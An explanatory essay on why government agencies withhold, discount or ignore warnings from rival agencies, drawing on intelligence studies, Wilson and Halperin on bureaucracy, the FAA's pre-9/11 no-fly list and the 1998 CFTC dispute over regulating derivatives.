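# Why government agencies discount, withhold or ignore warnings from rival agencies

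## How a warning passes between agencies and where it can be lost

Governments divide the work of watching for danger among many agencies. Customs officers inspect cargo, while intelligence services track foreign armies and terrorist groups. The agency that first sees a danger often lacks the power to act on it, so it has to pass the information to another agency. Sometimes the information never arrives or has no effect when it does.

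In 2001 the CIA did not alert other agencies that a member of al-Qaeda had entered the United States. He later took part in the attacks of 11 September. Sales (2010), in *Share and Share Alike*, a law-review study of why US intelligence agencies keep information from each other, calls this a refusal and attributes it, along with some less famous cases, to agencies' rational pursuit of their own interests. Most research on such failures comes from intelligence studies, which developed around surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor, and conflict prevention, which deals with governments that respond late, or not at all, to signs of war and mass atrocity abroad.

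### What counts as a warning

A warning is a message that a specified harm is likely enough to call for action the receiver has not yet taken.

A warning from one agency to another is a message, although the word can also mean a mission or a habit of mind, as Proctor (2024) notes. In an earlier work, *(Re)defining Warning*, Proctor (2023) reviewed the doctrine and literature for the US National Intelligence University and concluded that collecting and analysing information does not amount to warning. Someone must explicitly communicate the result to a person with the authority or means to act, and cannot rely on a routine report to do this. Grabo, an analyst with thirty years' experience, goes further in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*. She writes that a warning that exists only in an analyst's mind is useless, and that the decision-maker "must know that he has been warned."

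An invented case shows how a warning differs from raw data, a forecast and a policy demand. A customs service finds eleven shipping manifests that list the wrong weights for the declared goods. The manifests are raw data. An analyst makes a forecast by working out that the containers probably hold scrap lithium batteries and that a fire in the port is more likely this summer than last. The forecast becomes a warning when the customs service writes to the port authority that these containers, now beside the fuel store, may catch fire in the heat and should be moved. If the customs service also asks the minister for the right to open every container in the country, that request is a policy demand, and would be one even if no container were dangerous this year.

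*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) describes warnings as a variable mix of knowledge claims, relevance claims and action claims. A forecast consists mostly of knowledge claims, and a policy demand mostly of action claims. The mixture causes trouble because officials are used to finding a demand in the warnings they receive. According to *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020), decision-makers hear warnings from all sides, typically tied to requests for more spending, and their training leads them to look for the interest behind a claim. Some experts, however, want only to be "heard and understood" and have no wish to see their advice acted on, so their messages are closer to forecasts.

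How likely an event must be to justify a warning depends on the harm it would do. Grabo thought that a judgment in early December 1941 of even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the US Navy to disperse its fleet. So a warning can be good even if the event it describes will probably not happen.

The definition does not specify when the harm must occur, except that there must still be time to act. Official definitions have often specified a period, usually by separating "strategic" warning, given months or years ahead, from "tactical" warning of something imminent. Proctor objects that organisations can use these distinctions to claim a field of work or avoid an inconvenient task. If strategic warning covers dangers six months to two years away, the office responsible for it can ignore a danger expected in five years.

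### Separate agencies and rival agencies

Two agencies are separate if each has its own head, staff and budget. They are rivals if they also compete for authority, budget, credit or the attention of the same superiors. A weather service and a patent office, for example, are separate but probably not rivals.

Sales gives the fullest account of what turns separate intelligence agencies into rivals. He argues that they seek both influence over senior policymakers and autonomy, by which he means the ability to pursue their core priorities without outside interference. Influence is close to zero-sum, because a president who listens more to one agency listens less to another. Agencies therefore compete for the limited space in the president's daily intelligence digest.

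Autonomy causes conflict when two agencies can plausibly claim the same problem. Sales imagines a spy inside the US nuclear regulator. The CIA would want to leave him in place and feed false information through him, while the FBI would want to arrest him and prosecute him in public. A public trial would end his usefulness to the CIA, so whichever agency controls the case decides which plan is carried out.

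Sales expects agencies to be more reluctant to share with a direct competitor than with a remote one. He gives the FBI and the National Security Agency as an example of direct competitors, since both intercept communications. He describes his evidence for these motives as anecdotal, and the theory was built for intelligence agencies, so applying it to a health ministry or a port takes some care.

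In the invented case, the customs service and the port authority are rivals. They answer to the same minister, and both have asked her for control of a new inspection yard.

### The six links

A warning from one agency to another takes effect only if six things happen. The first agency notices the danger and passes the warning on. The second receives it, believes it, accepts the matter as its own task, and acts.

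Other writers divide the process differently. Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011), in *'Worse, Not Better?'*, a study of conflict warning in the European Union, use a loop of four tasks: forecasting, warning, prioritising and considering action. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, sorts failures into analytical, process and political ones and grades each on a scale, since a government can still ignore an accurate, well-delivered warning. Both schemes follow a warning towards the people who decide. When a warning crosses between agencies, the receiver can also believe it fully but think that somebody else should deal with it, so this section treats belief and acceptance as separate links. Ikani allows for the same problem by including, among her conditions for full success, that decision-makers understand it is their responsibility to consider a response. Meyer likewise asks governments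 to be clear about who must decide whether to act on a warning.

Three kinds of failure sit at different places on this chain.

**Withholding** breaks the chain at the second link, when the sender has the warning but does not pass it on, passes it on late, or leaves out its substance. The term does not imply wrongdoing, because an agency may have a compelling reason to keep something back, such as the safety of an informant.

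**Discounting** happens at the fourth link, when the receiver gives the warning less weight because of who sent it. A receiver who disbelieves the warning after studying the evidence and finding it weak is not discounting it.

**Ignoring** happens at the fifth or sixth stage, when the receiver has the warning and does not reject it, but takes no action. An agency that weighs the warning and decides not to act has rejected the call for action, not ignored it. Grabo points out that policymakers may have good reason for more restraint than their analysts would like, because mobilising against a feared attack is expensive, alarms the public and may provoke the strike it was meant to deter.

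Over time, a failure at one link also causes failures at others. Brante and colleagues stress that senders and receivers of warnings build up a shared history, which affects how far they trust each other and how well they communicate. A customs officer whose last three warning letters were dismissed may not write a fourth. An observer who looks only at the fourth case will see the officer withholding a warning and miss the earlier discounting that led to it.

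### One fire, three explanations

Suppose the containers burn, and journalists find that the customs service had identified the batteries three weeks earlier and that the port authority never moved them. At least three explanations would be consistent with those facts.

In one case, customs officers withheld the substance of the warning because they wanted to make the seizure themselves. They sent the port only a line in a weekly bulletin about "irregularities in certain consignments". In another, the full letter arrived, but the port's duty manager discounted it because he decided that customs was exaggerating to win the inspection yard. He asked for a laboratory report that he would never have asked his own safety inspector to provide. In the last, the manager believed the letter but ignored it. He filed it because nobody at the port had the job of dealing with misdeclared cargo, and he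 assumed that customs would come and take the containers away.

From outside, all three cases look like a port that had a warning and did nothing. The people involved also have reasons to give misleading accounts. Customs can produce the bulletin as proof that it warned the port. The manager who filed the letter may say afterwards that he doubted it, since doubt sounds better than neglect, and the manager who did doubt it may say that the letter was unclear. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need the text as sent, the time it was received, and any note made before the fire explaining the port's response.

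Brante and colleagues complain that studies of failure search for warning signs but rarely check whether anyone turned those signs into a deliberate warning, or whether the intended person received it and understood it as one. Meyer and Otto (2016) similarly argue in *How to warn* that research on conflict prevention puts too much weight on missing political will and treats the warning itself as unproblematic. If they are right, some well-known "ignored" warnings may never have been properly given.

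### The same-message test

All three failures can happen without rivalry. Letters get lost between friendly offices, and tired managers file warnings without acting on them. To find out whether rivalry made the difference, one has to ask whether the agency would have treated the same message, with the same evidence, differently had it come from its own staff.

At the port, this means asking whether the duty manager would have moved the containers if his own safety inspector had warned him. If he leaves the inspector's memos unread too, the port handles all warnings badly, and its relations with customs have little to do with the fire. The test for withholding is whether customs officers would have sent the finding promptly and in full to another branch of their own service.

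A yes shows that the boundary between the agencies mattered, but not that anyone was unfair. The inspector may have been right nine times out of ten and the customs service four times out of ten, which would have given the manager grounds for treating them differently.

It is very hard to test whether an agency discounts a warning because of who sent it. A warning normally comes once, from one source, so nobody sees how the agency would have responded had it come from another. Internal and external warnings also rarely come with the same evidence. A colleague in the same agency can open the file and answer questions, while a message from another agency often arrives with its sources removed, so a receiver who trusts it less may just have less evidence to judge it by.

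The closest natural comparison involves governments rather than agencies. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Biden administration fully accepted its own intelligence services' warnings. The United States repeatedly warned France and Germany, but they remained unconvinced. Ikani reports that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack came and had to leave overland. She attributes much of the doubt to the US failure over Iraq's weapons two decades earlier and to American surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. This looks like discounting, but nothing shows that the three governments saw the same evidence, and the memory of Iraq was a reasonable ground for caution. Brante and colleagues report a similar preference inside the European Union, where the large member states tend to rely on their own national sources. They also suggest that leaders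 may trust a close adviser's warning of humanitarian consequences more than the same message from a non-governmental organisation. These comparisons make it plausible that the sender affects how a warning is received, but they don't measure the effect.

Sales calls his conclusions "necessarily tentative" because so much about how agencies share information presumably remains classified. The cases that do become public are a skewed sample, because inquiries follow disasters. When a warning works, the harm may never occur, and as Grabo remarks, a non-event attracts no attention. Nobody therefore knows how many warnings agencies accept from rivals, so nobody can say whether a notorious refusal was typical. According to one reviewer, *Warning about War*, by Meyer, de Franco and Otto, shows that warnings are rarely as clear or as numerous at the time as they seem in hindsight.

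Investigators are left with indirect evidence. They can compare how an agency handled similar warnings from inside and outside, or look for reasons that officials wrote down before they knew the outcome. They have to read this evidence with six mechanisms in mind, each of which could make the sender's identity matter. Several of these act on more than one link in the chain, so finding where a warning was lost narrows the possible causes but does not identify one.

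| Mechanism | How it could stop a warning | Link it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Mission essence | Staff overlook or set aside dangers outside the tasks they see as central to their agency. | Noticing; accepting as a task |
| Jurisdiction | Officials fear that sharing or accepting a warning will give a rival a say over their territory. | Passing on; accepting as a task |
| Credit | The sender keeps the warning so that a rival cannot take the praise for using it. | Passing on |
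| Blame | Officials avoid giving or receiving a warning that could later make them responsible. | Passing on; receiving; accepting as a task |
| Classification | Secrecy rules keep the warning, or the evidence for it, from those who could act. | Passing on; receiving; believing |
| Source credibility | The receiver judges the sender incompetent or dishonest on the matter, rightly or wrongly. | Believing |

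## Mission essence and warnings outside an agency's central task

The port manager believed the customs letter but filed it because misdeclared cargo was nobody's job at the port, not out of hostility to the customs service. Two well-known accounts of bureaucracy help explain why agencies treat some dangers as their own work and set others aside. Both start from what an agency's people think the agency is for.

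### What agencies fight for

In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, Halperin and Clapp define an agency's essence as its dominant group's view of what the agency's missions and capabilities should be. This view can change when a different profession or branch takes over the senior posts. It also doesn't have to match the law or the daily workload. An agency can spend a good part of its budget on work that its leaders regard as a sideline.

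For decades after the US Air Force became a separate service in 1947, for example, its leading officers saw its essence as flying combat aircraft, above all bombers that could carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. The Air Force also had the job of transporting the Army's soldiers and supplies, but its leaders never saw that as the point of the service and put less into it.

Halperin predicted from this that an agency fights hardest for the money and equipment its essence requires, and resists anyone who tries to take away the functions central to it. The agency is largely indifferent to its other work, and may even try to get rid of a sideline that starts to eat into the budget. Quarrels between the American armed services fit these predictions well. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the "Revolt of the Admirals" of 1949, a public clash between the Navy and the new Air Force, to the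 years between the world wars, when the Navy tried to restrict the Army's land-based aviation. In the 1960s the Pentagon tried to buy one aircraft, the TFX, for both the Navy and the Air Force. The Navy's version never entered service, and the Air Force bought far fewer than planned. *The TFX Decision* (Talbot, 1992) attributes this outcome to organisational paradigms and bureaucratic politics.

### What staff notice

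James Q. Wilson (1989), an American political scientist, started lower down the hierarchy. In *Bureaucracy*, he drew on studies of the military, the Forest Service, the Postal Service, prisons, schools and many other bodies to argue that each agency builds its culture on its critical tasks, the work that lets it cope with its main problem if key staff do it well. Culture is the lasting, shared way staff think about that work and about their relations with each other. An agency has a sense of mission when nearly all its managers and front-line staff share the culture and approve of it.

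Wilson began with tasks because official goals are too vague for staff to work out from them what to do. davekasten, a blogger who reviewed the book, gives the example of promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States, and quotes Wilson's remark that "tasks and goals are not connected in the straightforward way" that means are connected to ends. Staff therefore get their idea of the job from the situations they face, the training they arrived with and the colleagues they admire. This makes them good at the critical task, but work outside the culture gets less energy and fewer resources, and staff resist new tasks that don't seem to belong.

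Halperin explains what agencies fight for, while Wilson explains what their staff notice and do well. A fight over essence produces memos, leaks and testimony to Congress, but if staff simply fail to notice a warning, there may be no record at all, because nobody made a decision. A new agency head who cares about a neglected danger would change the essence in Halperin's sense fairly quickly, but the staff would still have the habits that Wilson describes.

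### How essence could stop a warning

Neither book is mainly about warnings. Put together, though, they supply an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. An agency directs attention, money and promotion towards its central task.
2. The dangers an agency sees and warns about mostly concern its own central task.
3. If two agencies have different central tasks, a warning from one will usually concern work that is marginal to the other.
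4. The people who receive the warning then have no routine for using it, and nobody will reward them for inventing one.
5. Busy people tend to leave such messages alone.

A routine here means something quite dull, such as a form, a deadline or an officer whose name is on the task.

The third step fails when two agencies do the same kind of work, because a warning from one would reach people at the other who knew what to do with it. Mission essence therefore explains little about direct competitors such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, which Sales expects to share least with each other. It explains the most about agencies whose work barely overlaps, some of which are not rivals.

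The argument does not require officials to bear ill will toward the other agency, or to fear for their own agency's autonomy, which Wilson also thought agencies prize. *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (Kettl, 2012) applies Wilson's approach to a failure in which officials at each level worked within their own culture, and breakdowns between the cultures led to disaster.

In principle, the same-message test can show whether an agency ignores a warning because it falls outside the agency's central task or because of hostility to the rival that sent it. If the subject matters more than the sender, the agency would ignore the same warning from its own staff too.

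### Twelve names

In September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, kept a "no-fly" list of people airlines were not allowed to carry. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, found that the list contained 12 names. The State Department's list of known and suspected terrorists, called TIPOFF, contained some 60,000.

The State Department kept the TIPOFF list for its own central task of checking visa applicants and people seeking to enter the country, so a name on it was not quite a warning to the FAA. Nobody had written to the FAA to say that these people should not board aircraft. The two agencies were also not rivals in any strong sense. The case can still test whether an agency seeks and uses what another agency knows about a danger outside the first agency's main work.

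Much of what the 9/11 Commission found about the FAA's leaders fits the theory. Congress had told the agency to regulate aviation safety and security and also to promote the industry. In 2001 the pressing problems were crowded airports and angry passengers. Jane Garvey, who headed the FAA, recalled that "every day in 2001 was like the day before Thanksgiving", and Congress was busy with a passenger bill of rights. The FAA had a 40-person intelligence unit, whose watch office received about 200 items a day. Neither Garvey nor her deputy routinely read the daily intelligence, and staff screened what they did see. Garvey was unaware of much of the information her own unit held about hijacking threats.

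That last detail matters more than the gap between 12 and 60,000, because if the FAA's leaders paid little attention to hijacking intelligence from their own staff, the border between agencies was not what stopped it. A staff study for the 9/11 Commission describes the FAA's intelligence office as highly capable but poorly connected to the top policymakers, who wanted either an actual incident or "specific and credible" evidence of a threat before they would act urgently. People in counterterrorism knew that such evidence was rare.

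The rule that a person had to pose a "direct" threat to aviation to be put on the no-fly list also looks like a product of the FAA's main task. At the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004), Claudio Manno, an intelligence official, explained that the FAA listed people whom intelligence reports had specifically linked to plans against civil aviation. John Lehman, one of the commissioners, asked whether it was then all right for terrorists to fly so long as they were "terrorists in other things". His question was fair. The FAA had sorted suspects by their known interest in aircraft, as an aviation agency would, so someone known only for bombing buildings did not qualify for the list.

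The other agencies also treated aviation as marginal. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that a single employee ran the civil aviation security programme at FBI headquarters, and only part-time until 1998. The FAA's representative at the FBI spent nearly 40% of his time on FBI assignments, including the 1998 embassy bombings in Africa. Intelligence officers also had little incentive to supply names for watchlists. According to the Commission's *Staff Statement 2*, they saw this as a chore and not as part of their core work.

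Mission essence doesn't fully explain the FAA's case, because security was part of the agency's legal mission and the agency did not neglect it across the board. It was installing explosives detectors at airports, because bombs had killed more airline passengers than hijackers had and nobody had hijacked an airliner inside the United States for a decade. Cathal Flynn, a former head of its security branch, said in his statement that the FAA's administrators had given him steady and effective support. Flynn was defending his own period in office, but his account doesn't fit an agency that was indifferent to terrorism. A narrower explanation, that the FAA's essence covered only the kind of attack it had met before, doesn't quite work either, because a list of suspects is useful against bombers too, and some of the 12 were on it because of a plot to blow up airliners over the Pacific.

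### Access, cost and ignorance

According to Law & Liberty's summary, Wilson attributed agencies' problems to constraints that outsiders impose as well as to culture. The FAA faced many such constraints.

One obstacle was access to the names. According to the notes to the 9/11 Commission's report, intelligence agencies had to approve every no-fly listing to protect their sources. The FAA's intelligence chief told the Commission's staff that to use all of TIPOFF, the agency would have had to get each of the 60,000 names cleared separately. The intelligence agencies also worried that foreign airlines might pass the names to their governments, or even to the terrorists. One FAA official said the agency could use an older version, TIPOFF "light", but most of its entries had no date of birth and could not distinguish a suspect from an innocent person with the same name. Manno, however, testified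 that the FAA could search TIPOFF, but only for a name it already had.

These were serious obstacles. Still, the 9/11 Commission's staff found no sign of a concerted effort by the FAA to get the names, and Manno confirmed that it had never asked the State Department for all of them. Since the FAA had not yet been refused, the prospect of refusal can only be part of the reason. Officials may have expected a refusal, since a former FAA security chief said that some intelligence colleagues had not welcomed his requests for better information, and he called their attitude "condescending". The staff also found no order from the White House or the Department of Transportation telling the FAA to get the names, and none telling the State Department to share its list. In 1997 a presidential commission had recommended using information about known terrorists to screen passengers, but it gave the job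 of designing a system to the FBI and the CIA.

Cost to the airlines was another constraint. The Department of Transportation's inspector general told the 9/11 Commission that airlines pressed hard to limit security spending so they could get on with "moving passengers and aircraft". A long-serving FAA security official summed up their response to security rules as "decry, deny and delay". Manno said at the hearing that the airlines could not have handled 61,000 names, and that in 2004 they were struggling with about 3,500. Lehman called this ridiculous, because airlines managed their frequent-flyer lists without trouble. But frequent flyers are easier to identify, because each gives the airline a unique number, whereas many of the suspects were known only by name.

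Practical burden is hard to separate from mission essence in this case. The law made the FAA responsible for promoting the industry, so its officials already saw delays as their problem when they heard a complaint about delays at check-in. A regulator without that duty might have cared less about the same complaint. The two explanations could be distinguished only if a document showed that officials wanted the names but dropped the idea because of the burden, and the Commission's account of the watchlist mentions no such document.

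Another cause is plain ignorance. Flynn testified in January 2004 that he had never heard of TIPOFF until the day before the hearing. Garvey could not say for certain whether she had known of it before the attacks. Manno had known of it, but the knowledge had not reached Flynn, the head of the agency's security branch. Sociologists call this structural secrecy, meaning that dividing work among offices is enough to hide information, even if nobody is trying to hide it. The National Academies point out that deliberate secrecy makes the problem worse in intelligence work.

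Essence may also explain the ignorance, since people don't look for lists that have nothing to do with their job. But if every gap in an official's knowledge counts as evidence of essence, no case could count against the theory. Access and cost seem to explain why the FAA could not have put all 60,000 names on its list, while inattention is the best available explanation of why it never asked for them.

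Later events give some support to this division. The FAA began running a watchlist for the FBI immediately after the attacks and had taken full responsibility for it by the end of 2001. An internal e-mail released by the FBI (2007) shows that by 19 December there were two lists, "No Fly" and "Selectee". By early 2004 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had taken over aviation security, was managing at least 3,500 names, nearly three hundred times as many as in September 2001. A much longer list had therefore been practicable, at least for a government that badly wanted one. But the attacks had also changed much else, including the law on sharing information and the airlines' power to object, so the increase does not measure the effect of mission essence.

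Eight years after the September 11 attacks, the No Fly and Selectee lists were still only subsets of the government's full terrorist database. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) examined how airline passengers were checked against these lists and judged the practice largely successful. Security is central to the TSA's mission of protecting transport, so something other than mission essence must have kept most of the names off its lists.

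### When agencies take on other work

Agencies sometimes adopt tasks they once left to others. The US Navy's traditional role was to keep the sea lanes open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Atomic Dilemma* quotes a 1950s speech in which an assistant secretary of the Navy said that new weapons had given it "a very active rather than passive role" and suggested the name "nuclear reprisal force". Another article in the magazine observed that the Navy had only recently decided to join the deterrent force and to make the enemy's homeland, as well as his fleet, a primary target. The magazine has always sided with the Air Force, which had considered that job its own, so the hint that the Navy was a latecomer may be a little unfair, but the Navy's role did change.

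The Navy had good reasons to broaden its view of its mission to include nuclear weapons. They attracted money and prestige in the 1950s, and at first the Navy could deliver them with aircraft carriers and pilots, which its aviators already prized. This suggests that an agency will broaden its essence when a new task brings money and prestige and suits the tools it already likes. A warning from another agency rarely offers either advantage. It brings extra work, and any new money may go to the agency that spotted the danger.

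Pressure from the top can also override essence. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that bureaucratic politics diminishes in crises and best explains the behaviour of mid-level careerists. This does little to help warnings, which are most useful before a crisis, when presidents are thinking about other things and mid-level careerists are handling them.

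Robert Gates, as US defence secretary, trusted in good relations between leaders. In Government Executive's *Culture Clashes*, he says the whole bureaucracy behaves differently when staff see their chiefs getting on and find that stirring up quarrels no longer helps their careers. Good relations may well reduce hostility. They would do less about neglect, because friendly relations between Garvey and the secretary of state would not have given anyone at the FAA the job of collecting names.

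Changing an agency's routines may work better than changing its employees' outlook. Before the September 11 attacks, immigration inspectors at American ports of entry checked arriving passengers against an automated watchlist as part of their job. Their managers had not asked them to focus on terrorists, and the inspectors told the 9/11 Commission that they did not even know the check was partly for terrorists. They therefore used other agencies' information without having any particular interest in it. At the FAA, someone would have had to think of a name before looking it up.

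## Jurisdiction and the fear that accepting a warning concedes authority

Mission essence explains little about why agencies that do the same kind of work resist each other's warnings. Another reason is that a warning often implies something about who should decide what happens next. Suppose the port authority moves the containers of batteries because customs told it to. The port loses nothing at first, but when the minister chooses who will run the new inspection yard, customs can cite the episode to support its own claim.

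### The concession argument

Spelled out, the worry rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. Authority over a problem tends to go to whoever others accept as having defined it.
2. An agency that acts on a rival's warning accepts, at least in appearance, the rival's standing to define the problem.
3. Agencies value their autonomy.
4. An agency will therefore dispute a rival's right to give a warning before it considers whether the warning is true.

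Which agency gets authority over a problem may depend on how the problem is defined, because the definition usually determines which skills are needed. The minister will want customs officers on the quay if she thinks of the batteries as smuggling, and safety engineers if she thinks of them as a fire hazard. This is a tendency at most, since legislatures also assign authority because of lobbying or habit.

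The claim that an agency concedes authority by acting on a rival's warning is weaker. A port manager who believes the letter can send his own inspector to the containers and record the result as the port's finding, without acknowledging the sender's authority. This doesn't work if the warning is public or if the sender issues it under legal powers. The claim should therefore hold better for a regulator's formal notice than for a phone call between analysts.

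If agencies resist a rival's warnings for fear of conceding authority, they will first question the rival's right to issue the warning, and address its substance later or not at all. An investigator can look for that order in the documents, but it doesn't prove the motive, because an agency that honestly believed its rival was exceeding its legal powers would reply the same way.

### Autonomy before growth

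Wilson argued that agencies often prefer autonomy to growth. As davekasten notes, he rejected the economists' assumption that agencies all consistently try to maximise the same thing, such as their budgets. The head of a small agency with no competitors may have an easier life than the head of a large one with three. Kettl, following Wilson, describes guarding turf as the work of executives, not front-line staff. Fear of conceding authority should therefore show mainly in what agency heads do, while their subordinates may continue to exchange information willingly.

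*Friend or Foe?* (2015), Madalina Busuioc's comparison of two European agencies, draws on several of Wilson's rules for how executives protect turf. According to these rules, executives look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to take over their own, are wary of joint ventures, and avoid new tasks that differ much from those central to the agency's mission.

The rule about avoiding new tasks predicts the opposite failure, in which neither agency claims the problem. A warning can bring unwelcome work as well as an unwelcome rival, and the agency that accepts it will have to answer for the result. Customs might insist that fires are the port's business while the port insists that misdeclared cargo is a matter for customs. The containers then stay where they are, just as they would if both agencies had claimed them and were still arguing. This differs from neglect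 because somebody reads the warning and chooses to disown it.

A theory that agencies sometimes claim problems and sometimes disown them could fit every case unless it predicts which they will do. Wilson's rules roughly predict that an agency will contest a warning about its core work if the sender could do that work itself, and disown a warning about work far from its core. The rules are less helpful for new problems that no agency yet regards as its own, such as private derivatives in the 1990s or the testing of AI models in a 2026 dispute.

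### Born's questions and the same-day reply

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a commodity, a stock index or an interest rate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) explains. A company whose loan has a variable interest rate can sign a swap with a bank, paying the bank a fixed rate and receiving a variable one, which fixes its interest costs. In a private deal like this, known as an over-the-counter derivative, the company bears the risk that the bank will fail. If the company bought a similar contract on an exchange, the exchange's clearinghouse would bear the risk of a default.

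The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is an independent US agency that Congress created in 1974 to regulate futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now. In 1993 it exempted many swaps from most of its rules but kept its bans on fraud and manipulation. By mid-1997 the main kinds of private derivative had a face value of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. The CFTC put their market value, which better reflects the money at stake, at a little over $860 billion.

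In April 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked the heads of the other financial regulators whether the government was watching the derivatives market closely enough. Handwritten notes of the meeting were made public in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. Nobody knows who took them, and the wording may not be exact. According to the notes, Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, said he did not disagree with the substance of what the CFTC was doing but thought there was a "better way to proceed". He said that if Born asked for public comment, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Born understood him to be asking her agency not to uphold the law.

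She went ahead on 7 May with a concept release, which a regulator uses to seek comments before it proposes any rules. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) asked, among other things, who should be allowed to trade swaps, what records dealers should keep, and whether dealers should hold a minimum amount of capital. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might loosen its rules. All existing exemptions would stay in force, and any new restriction would apply only to later contracts.

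Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) replied the same day in *Joint Statement*, on behalf of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets. They expressed "grave concerns" and wrote: "We seriously question the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction in this area". In the five-sentence text, which the Treasury Department (1998) released, they accepted that Born had raised important policy issues and proposed that the whole regulatory community deal with them together with Congress, but they did not discuss whether the market was safe.

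The concession argument predicts this order, and the notes support it further, since Rubin had apparently accepted the substance of Born's warning in private before he helped to deny her standing in public. The speed of the reply is less significant than it seems, because Rubin and his colleagues had known for weeks what was coming.

The release mentioned large, well-publicised losses on derivatives, but it asked questions and did not predict a specific harm, so it was not a clear warning. Born (1998) came closer in July, telling Congress in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that if it restricted the CFTC and a crisis followed, no other regulator would have the power to intervene in parts of the market. Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* later likened her to Cassandra, the prophet whom nobody believed. But in May 1998 she had only asked to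 be allowed to examine the market, so the case is a better test of how agencies respond to a claim of jurisdiction than to a forecast.

In June the three agencies sent Congress a bill to stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while a group of officials studied the market for a year. Born objected that the version before the House would require her to get the Treasury secretary's approval even to propose a rule. Of the study group's eight members, three would come from the Treasury, two from the Federal Reserve and only one from the CFTC. Meanwhile, the SEC and a Treasury bureau could finish their own derivatives rules. She said her rivals had already told another committee that the CFTC's authority should pass to them.

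Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, stated the concession argument's conclusion more openly than almost anyone else in the dispute. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, on 30 July, he said there was no consensus that the CFTC had legal authority to regulate the market "or raise questions about possible regulation" of it. He also conceded that the questions were legitimate and deserved study.

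### Why a question could do harm

The Treasury had a legal reason for its position that a regulator should need permission to ask questions, absurd as that sounds. John D. Hawke, Jr., Treasury Under Secretary for Domestic Finance, explained the reason to the House banking committee in July.

The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, generally bans the trading of futures outside an exchange. In 1974 Congress widened the act's definition of a commodity to cover nearly everything except onions, but it never defined a futures contract. The swaps market then developed without a clear rule on whether swaps were futures. If a court decided that a swap was a futures contract, the swap could be illegal, and the side that owed money might not have to pay. In 1992 Congress let the CFTC exempt such contracts without deciding whether they were futures, but the CFTC still could not exempt private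 futures based on most ordinary securities, such as company shares.

Hawke objected that the CFTC could impose conditions on swaps only if swaps were futures, so by asking what the conditions should be, it implied that they were. If they were, swaps based on shares and some contracts that insure against default might be void. The CFTC's promise to leave existing contracts alone could not fully solve this problem, because it had no power to make those particular contracts legal. The SEC had told Congress in June that the CFTC would have to treat swaps as futures or options to create the kind of regime Born was asking about.

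Born answered that her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none. She also produced a 1994 letter in which the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, whose members were the heads of the same four agencies, had told Congress that the CFTC could revisit its exemptions and add conditions. The letter suggests that the Treasury had accepted the CFTC's authority until the CFTC tried to use it. The Treasury's evidence of damage was thin. Hawke called some of it anecdotal, and it included a software company that had reportedly chosen to set up in Britain. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, pointed out in an internal e-mail that by the Treasury's reasoning nobody could ever discuss regulating any market.

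Still, the legal problem was real. This makes the episode harder to interpret, because an honest Treasury lawyer with no interest in protecting the department's jurisdiction could have drafted the joint statement.

### What the opponents believed

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, also thought that the market did not need this kind of regulation. In *The regulation of OTC derivatives* (Greenspan, 1998), he argued that Congress had written the Commodity Exchange Act to stop speculators from cornering grain markets and to protect small investors. He said that nobody could corner the supply of dollars or yen, and that the parties to private derivatives were professionals who checked each other's credit and insisted on strong dealers. A dealer who cheated would lose the reputation on which its business depended. He admitted that no widespread fall in prices had tested these safeguards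 since 1994, and he expected derivatives losses to "mushroom at the next significant downturn", but he still saw no reason to doubt the market's stability.

Greenspan did mention the Federal Reserve's "longstanding concerns about CFTC assertions of authority". But he also wanted lighter rules for derivatives traded on exchanges, where nobody disputed the CFTC's jurisdiction, and Born has recalled him telling her that even a law against fraud was unnecessary. Given these views, he would probably have rejected the same questions from his own economists. On the same-message test, then, the sender seems to have mattered little to Greenspan, and he refused because he disagreed with the substance.

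Rubin is a better candidate. Norman Carleton, a Treasury official at the time, later wrote that Rubin favoured regulating derivatives but was concerned about giving the CFTC jurisdiction. According to Carleton's account, relayed by The Baseline Scenario, a blog critical of Rubin, Rubin offered to have the President's Working Group put the questions to the public. Born refused outright. If this is accurate, it is about as close to the same-message test as a real dispute comes, because Rubin would have accepted the questions from one sender and not from another. But there was an innocent legal reason for the difference, since questions from the CFTC, unlike those from the Working Group, implied something about whether swaps were futures.

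Hawke's testimony contains a better clue that the Treasury feared a precedent. The CFTC had recently written to the SEC asking for more time to consider whether a plan for settling trades in government securities raised issues under its act. Although the CFTC had reached no conclusion, Hawke treated the letter as part of a general attempt to extend its reach, and hoped that it would not "go down this dangerous path". The Treasury borrows through the government securities market, so the issue affected its core business. It had already persuaded Congress in 1974 to keep government securities and foreign currency outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. If it had accepted a broad reading of the act for swaps in 1998, it would have found the same reading harder to resist for government securities.

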